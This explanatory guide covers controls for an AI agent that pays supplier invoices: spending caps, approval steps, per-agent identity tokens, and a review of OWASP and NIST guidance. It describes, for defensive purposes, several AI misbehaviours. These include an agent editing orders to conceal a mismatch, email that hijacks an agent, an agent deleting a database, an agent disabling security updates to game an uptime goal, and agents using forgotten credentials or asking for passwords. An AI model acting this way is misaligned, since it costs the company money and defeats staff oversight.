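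The objection to ranking failures by consequence is strongest for small incidents. An agent that alters a $20 order to hide a mismatch ranks near the bottom, but the same behavior could affect a $9,000 order next week. Staff should escalate any sign of concealment, whatever the amount, and keep the agent's permissions reduced until they understand what prompted the concealment.

### Protecting the invoice agent

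So far, the manufacturer has let the agent send any payment of up to $10,000 without approval. That rule limits each payment but not the total, so the agent could send 20 wrong payments of $8,000 in one afternoon and lose $160,000.

Suppose the payment service now limits the agent to $10,000 a day in total, and staff take three days to notice a problem and stop the agent. The most the company can lose through these payments is

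$10,000 per day × 3 days = $30,000.

The figure is the same whether a fraudster, a misread digit or a bad habit from training caused the payments. But it depends on several conditions:

- The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together. Fifty copies with a separate cap each could lose $1.5 million in three days.
- The agent must not be able to change the cap or reach the bank another way.
- Payments have to go out once a day, as the manufacturer's do. If the agent could pay at any hour and the cap reset at midnight, a period of 72 hours could include parts of four calendar days, and the limit would be $40,000.
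- The three days must include the time needed to stop the agent as well as the time needed to notice.

The cap also takes staff time. In the earlier example of 500 payments a month, about 125 were above $2,000. If the other 375 average $500, they total about $9,000 per working day, which fits under the cap. Staff would have to release the 125 larger payments themselves, which at four minutes each would take a little over eight hours a month.

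The company could then add three more protections. The numbers are again invented.

| Protection | What it prevents | Staff time per month | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap of $10,000 | Losses above $30,000 from payments the agent makes alone | 125 payments at 4 minutes: about 8 hours | Payments that staff approve by mistake |
| Approval for new payees and new bank details | Payments to accounts nobody has checked | 20 checks at 15 minutes, including a phone call: 5 hours | Duplicate payments and overpayments to existing suppliers |
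| Two-day delay before money leaves | Any loss, if staff spot the problem while the payment is waiting | 10 minutes a day to read the list: 3.5 hours | Payments that look normal on the list |
| Read-only access to orders and supplier records | Edits that hide a mismatch or redirect later payments | 60 corrections at 5 minutes: 5 hours | Leaks, since the agent can still read the records |

The benefit of the delay depends on how staff notice the problem. If they notice three days after the agent requests the first wrong payment, only one day's payments have left the bank, and the loss is at most $10,000. But if they find out only from the bank statement, the delay also postpones discovery by two days, and the loss can still reach $30,000. The delay therefore helps little unless someone reads the list of waiting payments. Some suppliers may also object to being paid later.

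Requiring approval for new payees leaves the $30,000 limit unchanged but makes the money easier to recover. Unlike a stranger who obtained the money by fraud, a regular supplier will usually return a duplicate payment or deduct it from the next invoice.

Together, the four protections take about 22 hours a month. If staff would need ten minutes to process each invoice by hand, the agent saves them about 83 hours a month, or 61 after subtracting the time spent on the protections. A company that can't introduce all four at once should start with read-only access, because the phone check gives little protection if the agent can edit the number on file.

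None of these measures protects the price list, so the company still has to keep it away from any copy of the agent that writes to suppliers.

### Giving each agent an identity

The payment service can apply a cap to the agent only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from everyone else's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's security specialists, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If the finance manager did this, the agent's requests would look like the manager's, and the cap would not apply. After a wrong payment, nobody could show whether the manager or the agent had sent it.

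Another shortcut is to give the agent an API key, which works like a password for software. These keys often stay valid for a long time and give access to a whole service. Anyone who obtains one can use it, and NIST warns that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

A better arrangement gives each copy of the agent its own account and lends it authority for one job at a time. For the manufacturer, it could work like this:

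1. The company registers each of the fifty copies under its own name and records the employee responsible for it.
2. When the finance manager starts the afternoon's payments, the login system issues a token, which is a temporary digital pass. The token names both the manager and copy 17. It works only with the payment service, only for amounts up to $2,000, and only for an hour.
3. If copy 17 hands part of the job to copy 18, the login system issues a second token with the same authority or less. It also records who passed authority to whom.
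4. The payment service logs each payment under copy 18, with the chain back through copy 17 to the manager.
5. The tokens expire. If someone finds one in a log the next day, it no longer works.

A thief could still use a stolen token within the hour. The system can prevent this by making the token work only with a secret key that stays with the agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing any agent or key that isn't in the company's register, and regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. This comparison could reveal a forgotten copy of the invoice agent that still has a working account.

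Companies also need to be able to revoke an identity quickly. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Okta, Twilio and others that commented to NIST want revocation at machine speed. If the manufacturer needs half a day to find and block fifty accounts, that half day counts toward the three days in its loss calculation.

An agent can undo much of this by asking for someone's password. NIST points out that the Model Context Protocol lets agents request more information from users partway through a task. Using this feature for sensitive information goes against the protocol's guidance, but the finance staff still need to know never to type a password into a conversation with the agent.

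Identity shows who made a request and on whose authority, but not whether the principal wants the action. If a fraudster's email hijacks copy 17, its payment request still carries a valid token. A reader commented under NIST's post that an agent can switch tools or delegate work during a task, and every step can be authorized even though the work has drifted from the user's original request.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do. The invoice agent is a fairly easy case because its job changes little from day to day. A general office assistant is harder, since a token narrow enough to be safe in the morning may block legitimate work by the afternoon.

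### What the published guidance covers

OWASP, an open-source security community, has published the most complete checklist. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten categories. Several correspond to rows in the first table above:

- goal hijacking corresponds to hijacking through content;
- identity and privilege abuse covers excess permissions and stolen credentials;
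- supply-chain vulnerabilities include unsafe add-ons;
- insecure communication between agents overlaps with unplanned contact;
- exploitation of human trust includes misleading explanations that win approval for harmful actions;
- rogue agents overlap with overreach.

The other four are tool misuse, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and cascading failures.

Failures in three categories can occur without an attacker. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* explains that tool misuse can result from an ambiguous instruction as well as from prompt injection. Auth0's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications Lessons* notes that cascading failures can start with a single fault that spreads from one agent to others. The third category, rogue agents, covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

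It is unclear what that last category, rogue agents, covers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit agent's deletion of a customer's database as their example, although the evidence doesn't show whether that agent was misaligned or mistaken. Auth0 describes rogue agents as "compromised", which suggests that someone has attacked them. The manufacturer should plan for agents that go out of scope without being compromised, whichever category it files them under. No category is specifically for honest mistakes, so a company that uses the list as its only checklist could miss a misread decimal point.

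The list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains as giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. This goes further than least privilege. The invoice agent might need permission to prepare a payment but not the freedom to decide when to send it.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to encourage industry standards, support open protocols for agents and fund research on agent identity and security testing, but it doesn't yet specify which controls a company should use. The initiative's page, last updated on February 18, 2026, invites responses to consultations that closed in March and April, including the request for information that led to NIST AI 800-5.

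The identity project belongs to NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. By November, the center had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. However, its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the demonstration as a "potential" project. The center accepts comments on a rolling basis.

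NIST's post on identity warns that, even without an attacker, an agent with broad access might delete whole datasets, and one with narrow access might find forgotten credentials and use them. Identity controls can limit such failures and show which agent was responsible, but they can't detect a mistake. Booth and colleagues also plan to leave agents from untrusted outside sources out of the project's first version, so it wouldn't cover a supplier's agent that negotiates with the manufacturer's.

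NIST is also preparing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalog of security controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls from the catalog for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on October 20, 2026, proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but the page has no draft of either. Its only overlay text is a January outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify rather than act. NIST had hoped to publish its first full draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025.

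The overlays will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they could cover an agent that deletes records by mistake, but probably not the deposit to the bankrupt supplier. The outline for predictive AI assumes that a company already uses NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. If the agent overlays make the same assumption, a small manufacturer may have to do a lot of ordinary security work before it can use them.

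| Guidance | Status | Failures without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Published in December 2025 | Tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way; page last updated in February 2026 | None named on its page |
| NIST identity project | Collecting comments; demonstration not yet confirmed | Deleted data and misuse of forgotten credentials, which it can limit and trace |
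| NIST control overlays | Agent overlays proposed, with no drafts on the project page | Probably those that affect confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Published in May 2026 | Specification gaming, misunderstood instructions, deception and cascading failures |

For now, the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most useful of these on failures that don't involve an attacker. In one of its examples, an agent tasked with maximizing a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The agencies recommend giving an agent explicit prohibitions, having it stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and increasing its autonomy in stages.

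Their general advice is stricter than the manufacturer's plan. They say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and sending money to suppliers doesn't really fit that description. The manufacturer could follow this advice by letting the agent prepare payments and having staff send them all. At four minutes each, checking all 500 payments would take about 33 hours a month, compared with about eight for the 125 larger ones. Approval fatigue would also be a risk, because staff would have about 24 payments a day to approve, most of them small and correct.
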